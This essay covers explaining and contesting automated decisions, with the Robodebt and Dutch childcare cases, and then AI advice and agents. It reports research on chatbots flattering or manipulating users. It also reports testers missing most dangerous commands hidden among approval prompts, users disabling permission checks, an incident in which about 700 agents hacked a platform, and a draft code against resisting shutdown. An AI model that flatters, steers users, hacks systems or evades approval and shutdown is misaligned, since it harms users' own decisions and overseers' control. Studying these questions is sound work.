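Even an office that explains everything can treat someone badly. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both the evidence they use and how they act on it. On evidence, they discuss its accuracy, the neglect of available evidence, and the use of morally inadmissible evidence. If an applicant writes that a flood destroyed the papers and nobody reads the letter, a perfect explanation of the decision doesn't make up for that neglect. Grant and colleagues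 treat violations of these duties as a weighty reason against opaque systems, so explanation matters to them partly because opaque systems can involve such violations.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a right to explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Both objections are weak when an office uses a two-part formula, because it can explain a score with almost no effort. They are stronger against a right that covers every automated decision, and anyone defending such a right has to specify what the explanation is for.

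### Understanding, contesting and changing the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) distinguishes three things an explanation can help people do: understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result in future. The applicant with 63 points needs different information for each.

| Use | What the applicant needs to know |
|---|---|
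| Understand | The formula, the threshold of 60, and why the office thinks income and documents are relevant |
| Contest | That the office has no record of a tenancy agreement, and how to show that it received one |
| Change the next result | That the score would be 48 with the agreement on file |

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that the last two uses start from opposite assumptions. Someone who asks how to succeed next time assumes the decision was sound and looks for something to change about themselves, while someone who contests it suspects that the office made a mistake and should change its decision. The two also need different facts, since a complaint of discrimination concerns characteristics such as race or age, which people can't easily change, while useful advice has to concern things they can change. An office therefore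 can't expect one sentence to serve both purposes.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered them the loan if their income had been £45,000. The bank can find this out by running its model again with different inputs, without knowing how the model works.

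To find such an explanation, a program searches for an altered case, x′, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ is the altered case, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′. The second term, d, is the distance between x and x′. λ sets the weight of the first term, and the program raises it step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The result is a case that gets the wanted output while differing as little as possible from the real one.

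Euros and documents have no common unit, so the distance needs a scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each input k, this measure divides the size of the change by the median absolute deviation, MADₖ, which is the median distance between people's values and the median value. A given change therefore counts for less if people differ widely on that input. The measure also tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

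For the applicant with 1,200 euros and one missing document, two single changes would turn the decision:

- With the document on file, the score would be 48.
- With an income just under 1,125 euros, the score would be just under 60. At 1,124 euros, for example, it would be 59.96.

If the median absolute deviation of income is 300 euros, lowering the income by 76 euros is a distance of about 0.25. The suggested scale doesn't work for the documents. Applicants are missing 0.4 documents on average, so at least 60% of them are missing none. The median and the median absolute deviation are therefore both zero, and the program would have to divide by zero. Someone at the office has to choose a number to scale the documents by instead. If one document counts as a distance of 1, the closest counterfactual is the lower income, and the office would tell a person in hardship that it would have helped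 if they had earned 76 euros less.

Feature attribution also ranked income first, giving it 12 points and the document 9, but the applicant can sensibly act only on the document. Explaining a decision by the largest contribution or the smallest change does not reliably give the person affected useful information.

Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals and taking into account what people can change. They also want offices to explain favourable decisions. For instance, an approved applicant with complete papers and an income of 1,450 euros would learn that the model would recommend refusal at 1,500.

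The researchers tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam results and race. The first results included impossible students, with negative grades or fractional values for race. The researchers then restricted race to the two values in the data and improved the distance measure. With these changes, the method described what would have had to be different for each of five students to get an average predicted score, and for both Black students this included being white.

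That is evidence that the predictions for those two students depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

### Why advice about the next application can fail

Recourse is a change that the affected person can make and that would reverse the decision. It matters for autonomy because people can plan only if they have some idea of what their actions will lead to, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argued in 2020.

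Some counterfactuals clearly offer no recourse, such as telling a job applicant that they would have got an interview if they were three years younger. Advice to supply a tenancy agreement helps most people, but not someone whose landlord refuses to write one. The office therefore has to ask what a particular applicant can do.

Even a change the applicant can make may not have the predicted effect, because a counterfactual usually alters one input and holds the others fixed, while in life one change often causes another. Suppose the applicant reduces their working hours so that their income falls to 1,100 euros. The office now requires a new statement from the employer, which takes weeks to arrive. With two documents missing, the score rises to 44 + 30 = 74. Huang and Grote describe a proposal by Karimi and colleagues (2021) to recommend actions instead of altered inputs, using a causal model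 to calculate the side effects. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use such models because accurate ones are difficult to build. Their choice is reasonable for explaining the past decision but risky for advising on the next one.

The model may also change before the person has acted. Suppose another applicant has an income of 1,450 euros, one missing document and a score of 73. The office correctly tells them that supplying the document would lower the score to 58. While the applicant waits for the landlord, the office retrains the model, and the weight on income rises from 0.04 to 0.042. The applicant's score with complete papers is now 60.9, so the model still recommends refusal. The office could avoid this by honouring its advice for a fixed period, say three months, and applying the old formula to anyone who follows the advice in that time.

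Finally, advice can improve a score without improving anything else. In Vredenburgh's example, university rankings use recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, so a university can rise by building a gym while its students do no better. Vredenburgh therefore prefers to tell people what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as repaying a loan. This approach is sound for loans but makes less sense for a hardship payment, where the office should find out whether people meet the legal conditions and has no reason to train them to do so.

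### True explanations that steer or pacify

When several explanations are true, whoever chooses among them can influence what the applicant does. The benefits office could truthfully write any of these sentences:

- "We would have paid you if your income had been 1,124 euros."
- "We would have paid you if we had your tenancy agreement."
- "We would have paid you if we counted a missing document as 10 points instead of 15."

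The first explanation will persuade many people to give up. The second will prompt them to send the agreement, or to object that they already sent it. The third directs attention to the council because it describes a change to the rule rather than to the applicant. Standard counterfactual explanations never take this third form, so they can suggest that the applicant needs to change even when the rule is at fault.

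Huang and Grote report that Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for choosing explanations out of self-interest. This can be manipulative even if every statement is true, because the office chooses an explanation for its effect on the applicant rather than its relevance to their claim. Even well-meant selection can be paternalistic. A bank that always mentions savings but never income in its explanations pushes customers towards a way of life they may not want.

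Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose giving the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote object that such an explanation is too narrow for contesting the decision. A rejected candidate who would have succeeded if they had been of another race has grounds for complaint, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection.

Disclosing every relevant counterfactual is difficult, however. A hiring model might still reject a candidate if only their race or only their gender were different, but accept them if both were. Testing every combination takes three checks for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An office could run the checks automatically and report only the combinations that change the decision, but someone would still have to decide which characteristics to check.

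Explanations can also pacify people. Lazar points out that feeling one understands something is different from understanding it, and a courteous, fluent letter can produce only the feeling. A survey asking applicants whether the letter was clear would not detect this. The office could instead send two versions at random and later check a sample of the refusals for errors. If 30% of wrongly refused applicants contest the decision after one version and 15% after the other, the second version is worse, even if more people liked it.

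### The evidence a person needs to contest a decision

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. They require only that this information establish a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. An upload receipt for the tenancy agreement would meet this standard, but the reviewer would still have to read the agreement to decide whether the applicant is entitled to the money.

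In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people can understand a decision perfectly and still be unable to challenge it. When a bank rejects someone for "insufficient credit history", that person can't tell from those words whether the bank has the right history. Stewart says evidence lets people verify the inputs, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test whether a different input would change the output.

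Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the resolved cases, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without any access succeeded in 1 of 11. People who received detailed explanations but no evidence failed in all four cases.

This is weak evidence that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and courts may order disclosure in the stronger cases. A single researcher also coded all the cases, and the paper's tables give slightly different numbers of failed cases. Fairness is a stronger argument for access, since people can hardly test a claim about themselves without seeing what it is based on.

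For opaque systems, Stewart proposes letting affected people run the model themselves up to 50 times, using the version that decided their case. In an invented example, Maria, who is 58, gets a hiring score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer must then justify the difference. Huang and Grote outline a similar scheme with a limited number of queries.

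The main advantage of this over a ready-made explanation is that the organisation no longer chooses the counterfactual. An organisation could still cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart adds unannounced audits and penalties. Applicants to the benefits office don't need such a tool, because they can do the calculation by hand.

The tool also would not reveal that the office lost a document, because it tests the model on the record as it stands. Wachter and colleagues hope that counterfactuals will help people find errors in their data, while Huang and Grote consider them an inefficient way to do so. The recorded value is the part of the explanation that helps. An applicant who reads that their monthly income is recorded as 12,000 euros instead of 1,200 will notice the error whether or not a counterfactual follows.

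### A procedure for contesting a refusal

The office should first notify the applicant before the refusal takes effect. Two weeks' warning gives the applicant a chance to prevent a mistake, rather than having to live without the money while the office reconsiders. The notice must state that the office used software in making the decision, give the deadline, and offer ways to reply by phone, by post, in person or online.

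The notice must also give reasons specific enough to answer. In this case it could read:

> We plan to refuse your application on 20 March. We have no tenancy agreement from you, and we recorded your income as 1,200 euros a month. You score 63 points under our formula, and we refuse applications that score 60 or more. With the agreement, you would score 48 and we would pay you. If you have already sent it, please tell us and we will look for it. If you can't get it, please tell us why. Please also tell us if the income is wrong or if there are other facts we should consider.

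If an official made the decision, the letter has to give the official's own reasons, since the 63 points may not have been decisive. Huang and Grote set such cases aside because they are harder to contest. An official can make a bad decision despite a good score, or correct a bad score. Stewart usefully suggests that if a small change to the inputs moves the score a lot, the organisation must explain itself even if it insists that a human reached the same conclusion independently.

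The applicant also needs a real chance to add facts, including any the form has no box for. Many will need help. Vredenburgh recounts that when Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature or paper was missing. A free adviser can tell them, and can also notice when many applicants have the same problem. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) treats legal representatives as a separate audience for explanations, alongside decision-makers and the people affected. An adviser might want the formula's error rates, which would only clutter the applicant's letter.

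A reviewer who took no part in the first decision should then decide the case, and should read the applicant's reply before the refusal. The reviewer needs the authority to approve payment and published standards for when to pay, so that applicants know in advance what counts as proof.

The last step is a remedy. If the reviewer finds a mistake, the office should pay the money from the date it was due, correct the record so that the mistake doesn't recur, and search for other people with the same problem, because many never complain. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants reply to the notice, including 120 of the 200 whom the office would wrongly refuse, and the reviewer finds the mistake in 110 of those 120 cases. At an hour each, the reviews take 300 hours. Ninety entitled people still receive no money, and 80 of them never replied. The office can reach those 80 only by phoning people who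 didn't reply or by reopening files that share a known fault.

Stewart's list of ways that contesting a decision can fail closely matches these steps. People may get no explanation, an explanation without evidence, evidence but no forum in which to present it, a forum without standards, or a successful challenge that changes nothing. Two national scandals involved several of these failures at once.

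### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that anyone could understand. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in 13 fortnights of seasonal work and claimed benefits during the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would assign them an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so they would appear to have concealed 13,000 dollars and to owe money.

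People who received a notice had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old. Vredenburgh observes that publicity about the averaging method helped people correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case. This supports the idea that knowing the general rule can be enough to start a challenge, although people who learned why the figure was wrong still had to find the payslips.

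Some people successfully contested their debts, but the scheme continued. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't rely on them. The government did not concede the point until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

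When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. It had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them. In 2023, the Royal Commission concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It recommended, among other reforms, plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a clear route to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

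Better explanations of individual debts would have helped some recipients, but the main fault was in the law and in how the government responded to losing cases. An early published ruling that bound the department in every similar case could have protected people who never appealed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For years it reclaimed the whole allowance from parents who had made small mistakes or couldn't prove they had paid their own share of the cost. Under this all-or-nothing approach, a parent who had received 10,000 euros and couldn't account for a contribution of 500 might have to repay all 10,000.

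A risk model helped select the applications that staff examined. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed high-risk cases received no information about why the model had selected them, so they could hardly have explained the selection to the parents. The Dutch data protection authority found that the administration had discriminated by using nationality as a risk indicator. In 2021 the authority fined the administration 2.75 million euros for unlawful data processing, which included keeping records of about 1.4 million people's dual nationality after they were no longer needed.

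Parents contested the decisions. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the administration's harsh treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. But the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so parents could take their case to an independent judge and still lose. Some parents who later asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out.

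In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), published in December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the government and the tax administration. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state promised each affected parent at least 30,000 euros.

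An explanation of the risk score would have exposed the use of nationality, which was itself a ground for complaint, but it would not have reduced anyone's debt under the all-or-nothing rule. For that, parents needed a reviewer with the authority to decide that reclaiming 10,000 euros over a missing 500 euros was disproportionate.

### Contesting a decision that nobody can explain

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* points out that a model can be reliable and still give the people it affects no insight into its outputs. Suppose the benefits office replaced its formula with such a model. It could still let every refused applicant have an official decide the case afresh, without ever seeing the model's score. The applicant would present the facts, the official would apply the law, and the two could discuss the reasons for the second decision. Contesting the refusal could then give the applicant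 some control over the outcome, even though nobody could explain the model's decision.

This works only if the applicant knows what to address. Vredenburgh notes that an appeals process doesn't help people who can't tell whether they should appeal. The office must therefore disclose the legal conditions and the facts it has recorded, even if it can't explain the model. It must also be able to investigate the question independently. An official can establish whether someone has a tenancy agreement, but a bank employee reviewing a prediction of default has no fact to look up, because the default hasn't happened. The loan applicant can correct the data and add circumstances, but can't show that the prediction was wrong.

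Appealing a decision takes work, and applicants in hardship often have the least time and energy for it. If an office relies on appeals to correct a bad model, its applicants do unpaid quality control.

An explanation supports a person's autonomy even when the decision is correct and there is nothing to contest. An applicant who earns too much to qualify can use the reason to decide whether to look for other help, move somewhere cheaper or apply again after losing a shift. If the office offered only an appeal and no explanation, that applicant could spend weeks on a claim they can't win.

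## Protecting a person's own decision when an AI advises or acts for them

An applicant who gets a notice of refusal must also decide whether to reply and what to write. They might ask a chatbot whether they have a case, or hand the whole matter to an AI agent, a program that can search files, fill in forms and send messages. Here the person who decides is also the person affected, as when a patient chooses a treatment or someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job.

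### What good advice has to leave intact

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the applicant that the deadline has passed, and they give up because they believe it. If it keeps mentioning how embarrassing an appeal would be, it may lead them to give shame more weight than they would have. If the office accepts replies only through its own chatbot, they can't avoid the advice. And if software has written all their official letters for years, they may not notice that a draft leaves out their best argument. Advice that respects the applicant's autonomy therefore has to inform them without steering them, leave them a real chance to choose otherwise, and not weaken the skill they need to keep making their own decisions.

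*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines part of this precisely enough to measure. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking the economy above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their view, which they submit because they are short of time.

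The definition deliberately leaves out a person's range of options, so even a prisoner can count as empowered within their situation. That isn't enough for autonomy on Raz's account. The definition also counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, and the definition seems right in that case. The loss is harder to judge when someone can no longer write a difficult message to their sister without help, because working out what to write may be how they find out what they think.

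### Whether patients must know about the AI

Medicine already protects a person's own decision through informed consent. The doctor must explain the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient must understand the explanation and agree freely. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the doctor must also disclose that an AI system helped produce the recommendation.

One argument for disclosure is that patients may care whether AI is involved in their treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must warn of a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant. The case concerned the risks of a birth, but one can also ask whether a reasonable patient would find the use of AI significant. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm went further in 2020 and argued that patients have a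 right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI, partly because of its opacity and possible bias. Patients can't use that right unless someone tells them that AI is involved.

The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, also writing in 2020, doubted that American law generally requires disclosure of AI use. Doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and conversations with colleagues, and nobody expects them to list these for the patient. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejected a general ethical duty to disclose, and warned that disclosure could help clinicians and developers avoid accountability. If a patient has signed a form saying "AI was used in your care", the hospital may treat the patient as having accepted the risk of the AI's mistakes.

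Cohen's comparison works best when the doctor has checked the recommendation and would defend it without the software. It is weaker when the software has replaced a step the patient assumes a person performed, such as a second reading of a scan. It fails when a recommendation contains a value judgment, a problem the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised in 2019 about systems that rank treatments.

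Suppose that 820 of every 1,000 patients with a certain cancer are alive five years after surgery, compared with 800 of every 1,000 after radiotherapy. Surgery leaves 150 of every 1,000 with lasting incontinence, and radiotherapy leaves 50. A system that ranks treatments by survival puts surgery first. A patient who would accept a 2 percentage point lower chance of survival for a 10 point lower chance of incontinence should choose radiotherapy. They need to know both pairs of figures and what the system ranks by, but not how the model arrived at the figures.

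Consent doesn't generally require explaining how the AI model works internally, just as patients can consent to a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands. A doctor should disclose the AI's role when it could change the patient's choice: when no clinician has independently checked the output, when the system is less reliable for people like this patient, when the doctor and the system disagree, or when the system ranks options by someone else's priorities. The doctor doesn't need to mention software that only removes noise from a scan.

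A right to refuse AI is harder to assess. Competent patients may refuse treatments that would help them, so the software's accuracy isn't enough reason to override their refusal. But a refusal may require another radiologist's time, which a hospital can't always promise.

### Persuasion and flattery in chatbot advice

A doctor has professional duties to the patient and usually knows something about their life, whereas a chatbot may be given only one side of a quarrel. People also often ask chatbots about matters where there is no test result to check.

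Chatbots can change people's minds. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates in which one side did better. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 77,000 people in the UK and found that personalisation mattered less than how developers trained and instructed a model. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate. Both studies concerned political and social issues, so they don't show that chatbots can as easily influence personal decisions, such as whether to leave a marriage.

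In personal matters, the better-documented problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic answers made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated these answers as better and trusted the model more.

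A chatbot can steer a user this way even if nobody wants a particular result. The user already leans toward one choice, and the chatbot doesn't raise the objections a friend might.

### Handing over value judgments

Sharma and colleagues looked for these problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

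Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs several of the researchers, puts the rate at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. If the 1 in 2,100 rate applied to a service with 100 million conversations a day, nearly 48,000 of them would have severe potential to distort value judgments.

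Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In the most common pattern for actions, Claude wrote complete messages or step-by-step plans for personal decisions. Some users asked dozens of times in one conversation what to send a romantic interest, received exact wording and instructions such as waiting three or four hours, and apparently sent the messages unchanged. Some who sent such messages later regretted it and made comments like "it wasn't me".

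These ratings measure potential harm, and actual harm is much harder to see in a transcript. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and that they had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048%. They found no such signs for value judgments. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may not return to report it. But a model's assessment of someone's values from one conversation can be wrong, and the study covered only one company's product.

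Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to harm the user received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its value judgments, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. Training a chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse, and asking users whether they are satisfied won't detect it.

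According to Anthropic, users in these conversations mostly took an active part. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer with little resistance. Less flattery would help, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to be told what to do. If the applicant asks whether it is shameful to live on benefits, the chatbot can describe how people have thought about this and ask what matters to the applicant. In Sharma and colleagues' scheme, that kind of answer has no potential to distort a value judgment. If the applicant asks when the deadline is, the chatbot should just give the date.

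### Approving what an agent does

An agent's mistakes can take effect before its user has read anything. Developers often call such software "autonomous", but Medsker and Virmani (2026) say in *The accountability vacuum* that this confuses two meanings of the word. Engineers mean that a system works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers mean self-government. Letting an agent work with fewer prompts doesn't automatically give its user more self-government.

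The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, in which the agent shows the user what it is about to do and waits for them to allow or refuse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

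Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts asking permission to run a command. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. They seem willing to disagree when asked a question they can think about.

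To test whether people pay attention to approval prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

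The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the check alone. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic benefits commercially if people let its agent run for longer. Even so, the gap between the testers and the check is too large for a prompt before every command to look like serious protection.

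By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had already written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, describing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). That may be better supervision than clicking through prompts, provided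 they are watching and the agent works slowly enough for them to step in.

### Alternatives to constant prompts

Users can limit an agent in advance by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it away from everything outside, such as the rest of a computer or the internet. A sandbox protects people even when they aren't paying attention, but someone has to reconfigure it whenever the agent needs a new ability.

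Another arrangement reserves the user's approval for the few actions that matter most. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans since August 2026, automatically checks whether each action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

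For actions that are easy to undo, a report afterwards may be enough. An applicant who uses an agent to answer the benefits office could combine these arrangements:

| What the agent does | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the tenancy agreement | Limit in advance: one email folder | The applicant can keep the rest of their mail private with a single choice |
| Renames and sorts the scans | Report afterwards | The applicant can reverse it |
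| Sends the reply and states the income | Approval | The office will act on it, and a false statement could have legal consequences |
| Withdraws the application | Approval, on a separate screen | The applicant could lose the money |

If the reply takes 40 steps, the applicant answers one or two questions instead of 40, and has time to read them.

An automated check can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it can't tell from a command that the applicant would rather not mention their divorce to the office. Such a check protects people from accidents better than it protects their choices. It may therefore be most useful for the agent to ask before it starts, when the applicant can still change the plan: "I intend to explain that you moved out in January because of the divorce. Do you want to include that?"

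### Microsoft's draft code

Approval rules also depend on the agent not bypassing them. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of principles for its own models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft's single overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. The draft ranks that control above finishing the task. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. Under the draft, an agent that got the applicant's money by bypassing an approval prompt would have failed.

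Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, pointed to an incident in July in which about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The code was still a draft, and Microsoft had not yet used it to train any model. The company asked for public comments over six weeks and planned a revised version for late 2026 that would guide models from 2027.

Even a model that followed the draft perfectly would provide only part of what autonomy requires. The users who sent Claude's messages to their partners had full control over the software, since they could close the chat at any moment, but they still let it make their decisions. Microsoft's consultation touches on this problem in open questions about whether a model should respect a user's boundaries and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state.

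### When delegation is an autonomous choice

People have always handed decisions to others, as when they let accountants do their taxes or ask a doctor to choose a treatment. Someone who lets an agent pick their insurance policy because they would rather spend the evening with their children is acting on their own values. On this view, warning that people decide too little for themselves is paternalistic, because it imposes one idea of a good life on people who have chosen another. Sharma and colleagues also accept that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering.

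The reply is right in many cases, depending on whether the person can take the decision back, knows what they are handing over, and has set limits on it.

People who delegate decisions to an AI agent must be able to take them back in practice. An applicant can cancel their subscription to an agent in a minute, but they can't easily take over if they no longer know which letters it has sent or where their documents are. An irrevocable arrangement can still be an autonomous choice, as when gamblers ask casinos to ban them for a year precisely because they can't revoke the ban. The ban is narrow, ends on a known date and protects something they care about. A general and permanent transfer of one's decisions has none of these features. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom can't justify selling themselves into slavery, because the sale would give up that freedom.

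Being informed means knowing what the agent will do, how often it goes wrong and whose interests it serves. An agent that chooses insurance, for example, might favour companies that pay its developer. This condition is hardest to meet when the AI has influenced the person's wish to delegate. If months of flattery have convinced someone that a chatbot understands them better than anyone else does, their consent to follow its advice is partly a result of that flattery. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the consent was informed either, since people gave favourable ratings to the conversations that misled them.

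Limits on an agent matter because a task is different from the values that make it worth doing. The applicant can let an agent find the tenancy agreement, fill in the form and even choose the best argument. But if they let it decide whether they deserve help, the agent is no longer carrying out their decision.

### Signs that a person is still deciding

Sharma and colleagues' ratings, together with the evidence on approval prompts, suggest some signs that users and the people around them can look for.

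| Still deciding | No longer deciding |
|---|---|
| Asks for reasons on several sides and weighs them | Asks "tell me if I'm a good person" and takes the answer as final |
| Changes or rejects some drafts | Sends personal messages word for word and returns at once for the next |
| Can explain the choice in terms of what they care about | Can give only the AI's recommendation as a reason |
| Knows what the agent may do and stops it when something looks odd | Approves a prompt without knowing what it allows |
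| Could manage for a week without the system | Becomes distressed or can't cope when it is unavailable |

How often someone follows an AI's advice is a poor sign of whether they are making their own decisions. A person who accepts every correction to their tax return may be deciding well, because they want the return to be right and the software is good at it. It would be worrying if they agreed as often with an AI's advice about whether to see their mother again. In that case, a friend could ask them a week later why they made the choice, and notice whether the answer mentions anything about the mother.

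## Meeting legal requirements for decisions about individuals

An organisation that uses AI to make decisions about people has legal duties to them. If the benefits office is in the EU, its duties come mainly from the AI Act of 2024, national law on how public authorities make decisions, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The same formula can lead to different duties depending on what the officials do with it, so the office should first find out whether its decisions are solely automated. In data protection law, this means that nobody is meaningfully involved in making them.

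### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

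There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

The benefits office has no contract with its applicants, and an applicant who can't pay the rent is hardly free to refuse consent. The office would therefore need a law that authorises automated refusals. Germany's social code has one, which lets an authority decide entirely by machine if there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure would miss, so it couldn't ignore a letter about a flood.

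In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment that EU lawmakers agreed on in May 2026. The existing Article 22 applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt a new text.

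An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by dividing the work with another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. After a bank refused someone a loan because of such a score, SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it.

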